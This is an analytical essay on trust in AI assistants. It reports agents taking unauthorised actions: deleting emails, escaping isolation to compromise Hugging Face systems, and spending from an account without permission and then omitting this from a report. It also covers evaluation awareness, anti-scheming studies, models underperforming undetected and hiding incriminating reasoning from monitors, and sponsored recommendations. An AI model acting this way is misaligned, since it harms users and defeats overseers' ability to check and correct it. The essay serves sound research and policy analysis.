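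SmarterArticles also describes a February 2026 case in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It had followed this procedure for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software seems to have dropped the instruction to wait when it condensed the messages to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop.

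If this explanation is right, the failure was as much one of competence as of alignment, since the agent lost an instruction rather than pursuing another goal. Better memory might prevent this kind of failure, but denying the agent permission to delete anything would have protected Yue's emails whatever the cause.

Users' complaints suggest that agents more often fail to ask for permission when they should than ask when they don't need to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified reports of failed delegation and found that 7.5 per cent involved actions outside the intended scope, and another 4.2 per cent involved consequential or hard-to-reverse actions taken without permission. Only 1.2 per cent involved unnecessary requests for permission. People may be less likely to post about a needless question than about a deleted file, so the true difference could be smaller.

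### Unauthorised actions in 2026

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The main cause was an unreleased, highly capable OpenAI research model operating with reduced safeguards. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

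The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour that month when it set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people, across 10 of 122 runs. One agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards, so these results do not show how often products on sale would fail.

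More cases became public in the autumn. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's reporting page in October, most of which happened in May or June. In one, a model kept trying after a government website blocked its request, and eventually downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its agents submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges at least 80 incidents, but no court has yet tested the claim.

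In November OpenAI also disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI is uncertain of the cause but thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, which would mean that a safety measure produced a new kind of misbehaviour.

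Incidents like these can happen without a model being hostile to people. OpenAI describes the July actions as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve the tasks it had set. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggests that training may have encouraged this. He argues, Financiarul reports, that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the result anyway and makes cheating more likely next time. His explanation remains a hypothesis for the Hugging Face incident, but in the hospital case the AI model that checked the work did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour.

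OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or cause data loss in realistic browsing and office settings, which are closer to booking a trip than hacking exercises are.

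AISI's tests of Astra suggest the opposite. AISI simulated the conditions of the summer's incidents, and Transformer reports that Astra again wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get it accepted, sometimes even when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. These runs took place with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

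The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI's simulation covered a wide range of ordinary programming work, while AISI's recreated one situation known to cause trouble. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model could succeed more often even if it were no more inclined to try. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, is unimpressed by near-zero rates of particular kinds of misbehaviour. He suspects OpenAI has suppressed specific problems without removing the underlying cause.

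Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since it found a problem through testing and acted on it. It also means that GPT-6 Astra's better record did not automatically carry over to its successor. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card, as quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations.

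### Honest reports about its own work

A user can often undo an unauthorised action if the assistant tells her about it. Yue's agent did not admit violating her instruction until she asked whether it remembered it. The agent said that it did, but its reply is weak evidence of what had happened, because a language model can produce a convincing apology whether or not the instruction was still in its memory.

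Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a worse case. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model could not get test currency for a programming task from the usual sources, so it spent some from an account it had no permission to use. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the money was worthless and effectively abandoned. The currency had no real value, but the model's final report omitted its source, and OpenAI did not find the case until September. OpenAI said the model had relied on its own view of the harm instead of asking the account holder.

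OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the most common failures involve simple deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Additional training reduced the rate of deception from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent on a set of realistic conversations likely to prompt it. Later progress has been uneven. According to the system card that Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

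Honest reporting is probably the easiest of the four requirements to check, because a reviewer can compare an assistant's account of its work with a log of its actions. The traveller can similarly compare the assistant's account with her bank statement. These checks work only if the record is complete and the assistant can't edit it.

### The same conduct whether or not anyone is watching

Testers see only a sample of what a system does, so they have to assume that it behaves similarly elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine this assumption. A model with a hidden aim might behave well in tests because it recognises them.

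Suppose, for illustration, that before testing there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden misaligned aim. Suppose also that aligned models pass a test 99 per cent of the time and misaligned models pass it 30 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 891 of the 900 aligned ones and 30 of the 100 misaligned ones would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 30 in 921 chance of being misaligned, or about 3 per cent.

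Now suppose that misaligned models recognise the test and pass it 95 per cent of the time. Then 95 of them pass along with the 891 aligned ones. The chance that a passing model is misaligned is 95 in 986, or almost 10 per cent, so we learn very little from the test.

| Invented example, starting from a 10% chance of a misaligned aim | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models pass 30% of the time | 3% | 89% |
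| Misaligned models recognise the test and pass 95% of the time | 10% | 36% |

Repeating the same kind of test helps only slowly. In the second case, it would take 29 passes to lower the chance as far as a single pass does in the first. Even that figure assumes the tests are independent, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. A failure is still informative, so testers should be slower to discount a failure than a pass.

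The best-known evidence on this problem comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers defined scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. As a proxy, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and apply written rules against deception before acting, then tested both models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

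On these evaluations, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour better would produce the same improvement. The share of cases in which o3's written reasoning mentioned being tested also rose, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when they inserted thoughts about being tested and more common when they removed such thoughts.

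Stated awareness can't explain most of the improvement. After training, it appeared in only 4.5 per cent of o3's cases. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them, that would account for only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. The rest was either real improvement or the result of awareness that the model did not write down. Apollo Research also notes that these models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly, and it did not find them proactively pursuing long-term misaligned goals. OpenAI said at the time that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming.

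The larger worry was that models were increasingly mentioning that they were being tested. In a separate training run that aimed only to make a model more capable, stated awareness of being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. Transformer reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". This is close to the case in the second row of the table, where a pass hardly changes the estimate.

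Researchers have been able to study evaluation awareness partly because current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's safety overview, this record has become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour. Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in apparently unrelated text, and stresses that most of these results come from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. Such tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but don't establish what it does unprompted.

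The release also worried some outside experts. Fortune (2026) reports that several were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending its technical approach until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitoring chains of thought.

Models can behave worse in a test than in real work, even when they recognise that they are being tested. In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have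 mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 22.8 per cent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions.

The matching between test and real cases was approximate, and six models are a small sample. Even so, the study shows why testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is worse. In the invented example, suppose aligned models misread the test so often that they pass only half the time, while misaligned ones pass 30 per cent of the time. Neither result would then be much use, because a pass would lower the chance of misalignment only from 10 to about 6 per cent, and a failure would raise it only to about 13.

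Models can also mistake real situations for tests. The AI Incident Database records an Anthropic research model that compromised a real company's application during an evaluation and stopped once it recognised that the target was real. It is reassuring that the model stopped, but a traveller needs an assistant that handles her payment card properly even if an odd detail in her booking makes the trip look invented.

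OpenAI has responded by combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for failures (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem of artificial tests, though it may detect a harmful action only after it has happened. The audits have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. But as HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説* points out, they do not show how often this happens in practice.

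Evidence of alignment can also become outdated when a system changes. When Apollo Research gave the retrained o4-mini further training in other skills, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the original 8.7 per cent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews other research in which harmless-looking training weakened a model's safety. It also describes an experiment in which a system that rewrites AI agents picked up an insecure practice from a corrupted test, and later versions kept it even after further development on a clean one. An updated assistant therefore needs new tests of its alignment as well as its competence.

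### Whose interests come first

A user's interests sometimes conflict with those of the provider or other people, and an assistant can't put everyone first. Infobae describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. The user probably didn't intend this, and an employee may not have the authority to disable a company's security alerts anyway. A stated order of priority that put security monitoring above a user's messaging preferences would have resolved this conflict in advance.

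The rules OpenAI used in its study with Apollo Research show what part of such an order might look like. The ban on covert actions and strategic deception comes first and overrides any conflicting instruction. A model that is unsure whether something breaks the rules should assume that it does, and one that cannot comply should refuse and alert a person. These rules put honesty above obedience, but they do not rank a traveller's interests against her airline's.

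Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values an assistant should follow when doing what a user wants would harm her or someone else. For example, the traveller might ask her assistant to invent a disability to get her a better room. If the assistant always does what she asks, hotels can't trust it and may stop accepting its bookings. If it weighs everyone's interests anew for each request, she can't predict what it will do with her instructions.

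One compromise is for an AI system to act for its user within limits that the provider publishes in advance, much as professionals do. A lawyer takes her client's side but won't forge documents for him, and he can know this before he hires her. Similarly, a travel assistant could refuse to lie to a hotel without breaking any commitment to the traveller, because it never agreed to lie for her. If her choice would harm only herself, such as spending next month's rent on a holiday, it seems better for the assistant to warn her and then do as she asks, unless the provider has said otherwise.

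Refusing is also safer than intervening. An assistant that declines to invent a disability leaves everyone roughly where they were, but one that reports its user to the hotel is acting on its own judgement and may have the facts wrong. According to Cross, the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 included a false murder tip that its agents had sent to the Philadelphia police. An assistant's published limits should therefore specify when, if ever, it may contact anyone on its own initiative.

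Conflicts between ordinary, legitimate interests are harder to settle. Manzini and colleagues imagine two assistants choosing a restaurant for users with different tastes. Each could insist on its own user's favourite, but the group might do better if both compromised. One assistant might also gain an advantage by committing first and leaving the other to adapt. A traveller might reasonably want her assistant to bargain hard with an airline but not with her friends, so even an assistant devoted to her interests would need to know which it was dealing with.

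## The company behind the system

The provider of a travel assistant can publish sensible limits on what the assistant does, keep to them for a year, and then rewrite them overnight. A traveller who trusts the assistant is therefore also exposed to the provider, even if she never thinks about it. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) write that anyone who uses an AI system is in an indirect relationship with its developers, the organisations that deploy it and the lawmakers who regulate it. They argue that in many of these relationships, users have little choice or recourse, and the more powerful parties commit to little.

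### The power to rewrite a relationship

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, examines this exposure in relationships with AI companions, where it is most personal. He asks who controls the relationship, whereas other philosophers have asked whether an AI companion has the qualities a friend needs. His argument doesn't depend on whether the companion has a mind.

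In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, released an update that removed sexually explicit role-play. People who had talked to the same companion for months or years found it "cold" and "distant", and some described it as a different person. During 2023 and 2024 Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, gradually tightened its content filters, and characters became evasive or refused to discuss subjects they had discussed before. Lange also counts the April 2025 GPT-4o update as such a case. Each time, the conversation continued under the same name, and users could do nothing within it to prevent or reverse the change.

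Lange argues that the norms of personal relationships, such as commitment and reconciliation, presuppose three conditions. These conditions are necessary for such a relationship but do not guarantee a good one.

- **Independence.** What each party contributes must come from that party and not from an outsider's specifications. Upbringing shapes a friend's character, but her responses are still her own. A companion's provider specifies its tone, style and conversational limits, and the companion only improvises within them.
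- **Non-control.** No outsider may have the power to decide how either party behaves in the relationship. A provider can design a companion's dispositions, alter them without resistance, and shut it down. A friend's employer or therapist may influence her, but neither has all these powers.
- **Non-substitutability.** No outsider may be able to replace either party while the relationship formally continues. When a doctor retires, her patients know that they are starting again with someone new. A provider can put a new model behind an old name and give it the old chat history.

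Companion products fail all three conditions. The provider can rewrite how the companion behaves, and the user can't hold the provider to account by talking to the companion. Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". He compares it to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him from beneath her balcony. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, Christian could not answer for Cyrano's words, and she could not reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian. Similarly, users who are told that a company runs their companion still can't confront the company within the conversation.

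Lange objects to combining this power with a design that encourages people to expect what they would expect of a friend. The power is not wrong in itself, since a novelist has it over her characters. He first argues that anyone who deliberately leads others to rely on them acquires obligations. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's confidence can't escape these obligations by saying she never formally promised anything or by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract, and neither can the firm that wrote her scripts.

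Second, Lange argues that meeting those obligations would not remove the whole wrong. Suppose the firm pays fair compensation and gives notice of every change, but keeps designing its service to produce deep personal reliance while reserving the right to reassign the adviser at any time. It still encourages expectations of continuity that it can't guarantee. Lange considers this a strong reason against such designs, though other considerations could outweigh it.

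Lange argues that three consequences follow. In "normative hollowing", the companion expresses concern and the user comes to count on it, but nobody in the conversation has taken on an obligation. In "displaced vulnerability", the user confides in the companion, but the company decides what happens to what she discloses. Replika's users had disclosed intimate details under one policy, and a different policy applied after the update. In "structural irreconcilability", nobody in the conversation can answer for the change and earn back the user's trust. Even reversing an update doesn't repair the relationship, because the reversal is another product decision by the same company.

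### Employees who follow a script

Employees also work under rules that an outsider can change, but their customers still form real relationships with them. Lange replies that a café manager can set a barista's hours, menu and uniform but can't specify how she engages with her regulars. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else.

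Some employers control more than the barista example suggests. Call centres script greetings, record conversations and grade staff on how warm they sound, so independence seems a matter of degree. But a call-centre worker can still refuse an instruction, resign, or tell a customer that the policy has changed and that she thinks it's unfair. Current AI companions have no comparable independence from their providers.

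A harder case is a dating service whose staff take turns writing to customers as "Alex", following a manual that the company revises every month. Everyone involved is human, yet the relationship with Alex fails all three conditions. Most people would probably say the company had wronged a customer who grew attached to Alex. This supports Lange's view that the problem lies in the arrangement and not in what AI lacks. However, much of the wrong looks like ordinary deception, and a customer who knew about the rota and kept writing would have a weaker complaint. Lange's example of Roxane shows that knowing about an arrangement doesn't make anyone answerable within it, but it doesn't show that the wrong is as serious without the deception.

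The argument also applies fully only to some products. Lange excludes ordinary tools such as an office suite, and customer-service chatbots that simulate rapport without inviting emotional investment. He includes AI therapists, tutors and assistants with long memories that people come to depend on over the years. Providers of general-purpose systems that people foreseeably use as companions must either discourage that use or accept the obligations that come with it. If the provider changes the assistant to the disadvantage of a traveller who only books flights, she has the simpler complaint that the provider broke its commitment to her.

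Lange proposes three design principles. Providers should not let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless they are willing to honor that promise. They should separate their commercial interests from their power over established relationships, for instance through independent review of updates and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. They should also provide continuity or avoid implying it, which could mean letting users take their history elsewhere or postpone a personality change. Lange accepts that these measures only mitigate the problem, which users would avoid by hosting and controlling the companion themselves.

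However, providers also use the same power to repair faults. If OpenAI had let people postpone its correction of GPT-4o, some would have kept using a model that endorsed harmful ideas. It seems reasonable to let a provider fix a danger immediately, but to hold changes that mainly increase its revenue to a stricter standard.

### When someone else pays

A company that runs a travel-booking assistant can increase its revenue at the user's expense. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026) studied how language models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a sponsor's. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026) repeated those experiments on 12 models, ten of them open models that anyone can download. The researchers told each model that it was a booking assistant for a site with sponsorship agreements with three airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai,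 and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

Most of the 23 models in the original study recommended the sponsored flight. In the repeat, the ten open models did so in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. In another experiment, when the user asked to book with the cheaper airline by name, the open models still brought up the sponsored alternative 42 per cent of the time, and in 72 per cent of those cases they did not make the sponsorship clear.

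These experiments show what models do when a company gives them a commercial reason to favour one option, but they don't show that any travel company does this. The results are also sensitive to how the answers are scored. In an early version of the repeat, the AI model scoring the answers ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7 per cent.

A discrepancy between the studies illustrates the provider's power. The original results imply that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in about 71 per cent of trials, but in the repeat it did so in 45 per cent. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI most likely changed the model between the studies but kept its name. This change would have helped travellers, but they would have found a harmful one just as hard to notice.

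Users who suspected a problem could easily protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the open models' rate to 1 per cent. But the same study found a worse conflict that shopping around would not solve. When the researchers told models to promote payday lenders, the ten open models did so to a user in financial distress in 96 per cent of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

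The largest chat products mostly take a different approach, placing identifiable ads around or within the answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for the ads it introduced in February. OpenAI labels them as sponsored, keeps them visually separate from answers, and says they do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. Advertisers see only aggregate results, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics.

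*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) discusses other providers' practices, as does *Monetizing Intelligence*, a study of advertising and subscriptions by Ji, Xu and Feng (2026).

| Product | Where the advertising appears | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans | The current topic, past chats and past responses to adverts |
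| Google's AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Above, below and in some markets within the summary | The search query and the generated answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | In formats designed for Copilot | Signals from the conversation |
| Meta AI | Across Meta's other apps | What people do with Meta's AI features |

Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would carry no advertising.

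OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly, reaching an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put its reach at 89 countries. Geo.tv's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that the company has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes its plan to let businesses reach users in "more native ways". None of this breaks the promise about independent answers, but it makes the promise harder to keep. Sponsored agents also make adverts harder to distinguish from answers, since the agent's answers come from a service that the advertiser pays for.

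In March OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that users tolerate the adverts, but it is weak evidence that the answers have stayed independent. Trust would also hold steady if the adverts influenced answers without anyone noticing.

Adverts can make an assistant less useful even if advertisers don't influence its answers. In a survey of 1,000 American users that Ji and colleagues cite, 27 per cent said they would be less willing to use personalisation once adverts appeared, and an assistant that knows less about someone gives less suitable advice. Turning off personalised adverts in ChatGPT does not stop OpenAI from using the current chat to choose adverts, according to one of its help pages.

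Advertising also gives providers a reason to prolong conversations. Under a fixed monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat uses computing power without adding revenue, although a user who feels attached is more likely to renew. With advertising, each extra exchange is a chance to show an advert. A company can end up exploiting this opportunity without planning to manipulate anyone. For example, training a model to bring users back could reward flattery, as training on their ratings does.

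Yet advertising also pays for access. Ji and colleagues model a monopolist that offers plans with different combinations of quality, advertising and price. Each consumer values quality at some level *θ* between 0 and 1, which the company can't observe. If the company improves its cheap plan, some premium customers will switch to it unless the premium price falls. Serving a consumer is therefore worth only *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*) to the company, where *F*(*θ*) is the share of consumers with valuations up to *θ* and *f* is the density of valuations. If valuations are spread evenly, this equals 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for the lower half of consumers. A company funded only by subscriptions would give those people no useful service, but advertising revenue can make some of them worth serving.

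In the same model, people who never see an advert can also be worse off. Advertising lowers the quality of the middle plans, so premium customers have a worse alternative and the company can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers better off overall than either a ban or no limit. The result assumes a monopoly and depends on how much adverts degrade the service, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating all advertising as disloyalty.

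### Whether loyalty pays

Russell Hardin, whose three-place formula for trust appeared earlier, argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that I have reason to trust you if I believe it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine. It is not enough for our interests to coincide by chance, as they may while a provider happens to earn the same commission from every hotel and so has no financial reason to recommend one over another.

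Hardin's account suits companies because it requires only a reason to keep the customer, not goodwill. Suppose a provider earns 5 euros per booking and expects 20 more bookings from a traveller, worth 100 euros. A hotel chain offers the provider 15 euros to steer one booking to the chain. If the traveller were certain to find out and leave, the provider would lose money by accepting. If the chance of this is only 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10 euros, and steering her is profitable. The provider's interest in her future business therefore protects her only to the extent that she can detect disloyalty.

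Cases like this are hard to detect. The traveller in the Mumbai experiment may never learn that there was a flight at half the price. Manzini and colleagues point out that users know much less than developers about what an assistant optimises for and how the company has tested it. Reputation helps when a failure is as visible as GPT-4o's flattery was. But one poor hotel looks like bad luck, and someone would have to compare many bookings to suspect a policy.

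Competition helps only if users can easily leave. A rival assistant would have to learn the traveller's preferences from the beginning, and a Replika user can't take her companion to another company. Providers also have continuing relationships with advertisers, and just as much reason to take advertisers' interests seriously. Hardin's account therefore supports trusting a provider on matters that users would notice and could leave over, but gives much less support for trusting recommendations that users can't check.

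### Duties of loyalty

When clients can't easily check a professional's work, the law often requires the professional to be loyal to them even if loyalty isn't profitable. A lawyer, for example, may not secretly take money from the other side, even if her client would never find out. Someone with such duties is called a fiduciary. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies that invite people's trust and collect their personal information should have similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He thought their duties should be narrower than a doctor's, and did not want to ban advertising. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he extended the idea to companies that use algorithms and AI systems.

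The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the duty of loyalty further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Such a rule would bar the travel assistant's provider from ranking hotels by commission while presenting the list as advice. It could also let users enforce OpenAI's promise of independent answers.

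Lange's argument implies that companion providers should have stronger duties than most professionals. A doctor's patients are already ill when they come to her, whereas a companion provider helps create the emotional dependence that makes its users vulnerable.

Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may gain from conduct that harms users. A duty of loyalty to users would either forbid the advertising on which many online companies depend or be too weak to change much. Khan and Pozen also doubt that such companies resemble doctors and lawyers, and they worry that the idea would distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' market power.

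The objection about shareholders is easier to answer because, as Balkin replied, directors must pursue profit within the law, and a duty to users would be part of that law. The objection about advertising is harder because it depends on what the duty forbids. A rule against letting payments affect answers would leave most of the business in the table intact. A broader rule against any design that works against a user's best interests might cover training for engagement, but a court would struggle to decide when a conversation had gone on too long. The narrower rule seems a better place to start.

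Disclosure alone is a poor substitute for either rule. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted an AI less when a product they were looking for was labelled as an advert, because the AI seemed less neutral. If honest labels reduce trust, a company has a reason to make them hard to notice. Lawmakers may also prefer a simple ban where users are especially vulnerable. In 2026 US Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that would prohibit chatbot advertising to minors.

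### A pledge its maker could change

A duty of loyalty to users would not cover promises that AI companies make to the public. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

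Anthropic argued that stopping alone while its rivals continued would not make the world safer, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It also said that one company could not implement some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. The new policy replaces the pledge with published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

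The first reason has some force. If a pause would let a more reckless company take the lead, keeping the pledge could harm the people it was meant to protect. Changing a policy openly is also better than leaving it in place and ignoring it. But the pledge mattered most in the situation that Anthropic now gives as a reason for dropping it. A company with a long lead can pause without losing much, while one with close rivals is under the most pressure to continue without adequate safeguards. Competition was supposed to give companies an interest in serving their users, but here it gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a commitment.

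The resemblance to Replika is only partial. Anthropic's policy was a public document that did not invite anyone to feel attached to it, so Lange's charge of cultivating false expectations of friendship does not apply. But in both cases the company could change what people were relying on without their agreement. OpenAI says the independence of ChatGPT's answers "will always remain true", but it could revise that too, unless a law or contract binds it.

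A company could make such commitments firmer without making them permanent, for instance by giving an independent body the power to approve or reject amendments. Such a body might have accepted Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge. The public would then have known that someone with no stake in the company's competitive position found those reasons persuasive.

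## Evidence that outsiders can check

An independent body could approve or reject a provider's changes to its commitments, but the public would still need to know what that body had examined and whom it answered to. Similarly, the traveller can't read the provider's contracts with hotels or repeat its tests, so almost everything she knows about her assistant, beyond what she learns from her own bookings, comes from somebody else.

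### From the system to the user

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, model how people infer a system's trustworthiness from cues. A cue is anything a person takes as a sign that a system deserves trust, such as an accuracy figure, a company logo or a colleague's remark. In their model, an accurate inference requires that the cue be relevant, meaning that it varies with how trustworthy the system is, and that it be available to the user. The user must also notice the cue and give it the right weight.

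The traveller's judgement can go wrong at any of these points. The assistant's warm manner is irrelevant to how well it books flights. The provider may keep secret a commission agreement with a hotel chain, which is highly relevant. Error rates may be behind a link she never opens. Even if she reads that the assistant got 97 per cent of 10,000 test bookings right, she may give more weight to her own three trips. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than large-scale testing did.

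One person's assessment then becomes a cue for the next, which Schlicker and colleagues call a secondary cue. A developer tests the assistant and reports the results to a certifier, the certifier issues a label, and an employer sees the label and recommends the assistant to its staff. Each step saves the next person work, but information can disappear along the way. If the developer reports only overall accuracy, a certifier that relies on the report won't learn that the assistant fails most requests for step-free rooms, and nobody who sees only the label can find this out.

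A secondary cue also depends on the standards of whoever produced it. A certifier may have checked only data security, while a traveller who wants impartial hotel recommendations assumes the certificate covers both. Schlicker and colleagues define even a system's actual trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. A novice may reasonably accept 85 per cent accuracy because they would do worse alone, while an expert wants 95. The researchers accept the odd consequence that people can make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it. Their conceptual paper doesn't test the model, but it gives a good reason for every certificate to state the standard behind it.

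### Cues that are costly to fake

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects the system's real qualities, and it leads the intended users to judge those qualities accurately. A cue can meet the last condition for some users but not others. For example, an explanation of a model's reasoning may help an engineer but mislead a novice who assumes that any system that can explain itself must be competent.

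Liao and Sundar do not expect everyone to study the evidence closely. People use shortcuts, such as deferring to an authority, and a shortcut is harmless when it usually gives the right answer. People who trust whatever a recognised body has certified will usually be right if that body checks properly.

Truthfulness is harder to ensure, because a dishonest provider can copy an honest one's cues. Liao and Sundar borrow an idea from evolutionary biology, where a signal is reliable if animals that lack the quality it indicates don't have the resources to produce it. They recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues, including thorough documentation, audit records and certificates from established review boards.

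Expense alone is not enough, however. Liao and Sundar count any investment of time or money, and say that a user-friendly visualisation of a model's reasoning is more expensive than an accuracy figure. A rich company can buy a good visualisation for a bad model. The cue has to cost an untrustworthy provider more than a trustworthy one, as in the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where education signals ability because able workers find it easier to acquire. For a certificate, the condition is

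*c*ₜ ≤ *b* < *c*ᵤ

where *b* is what the certificate is worth to a provider, *c*ₜ is what a trustworthy provider pays to get it, and *c*ᵤ is what an untrustworthy provider would pay to get it while remaining untrustworthy.

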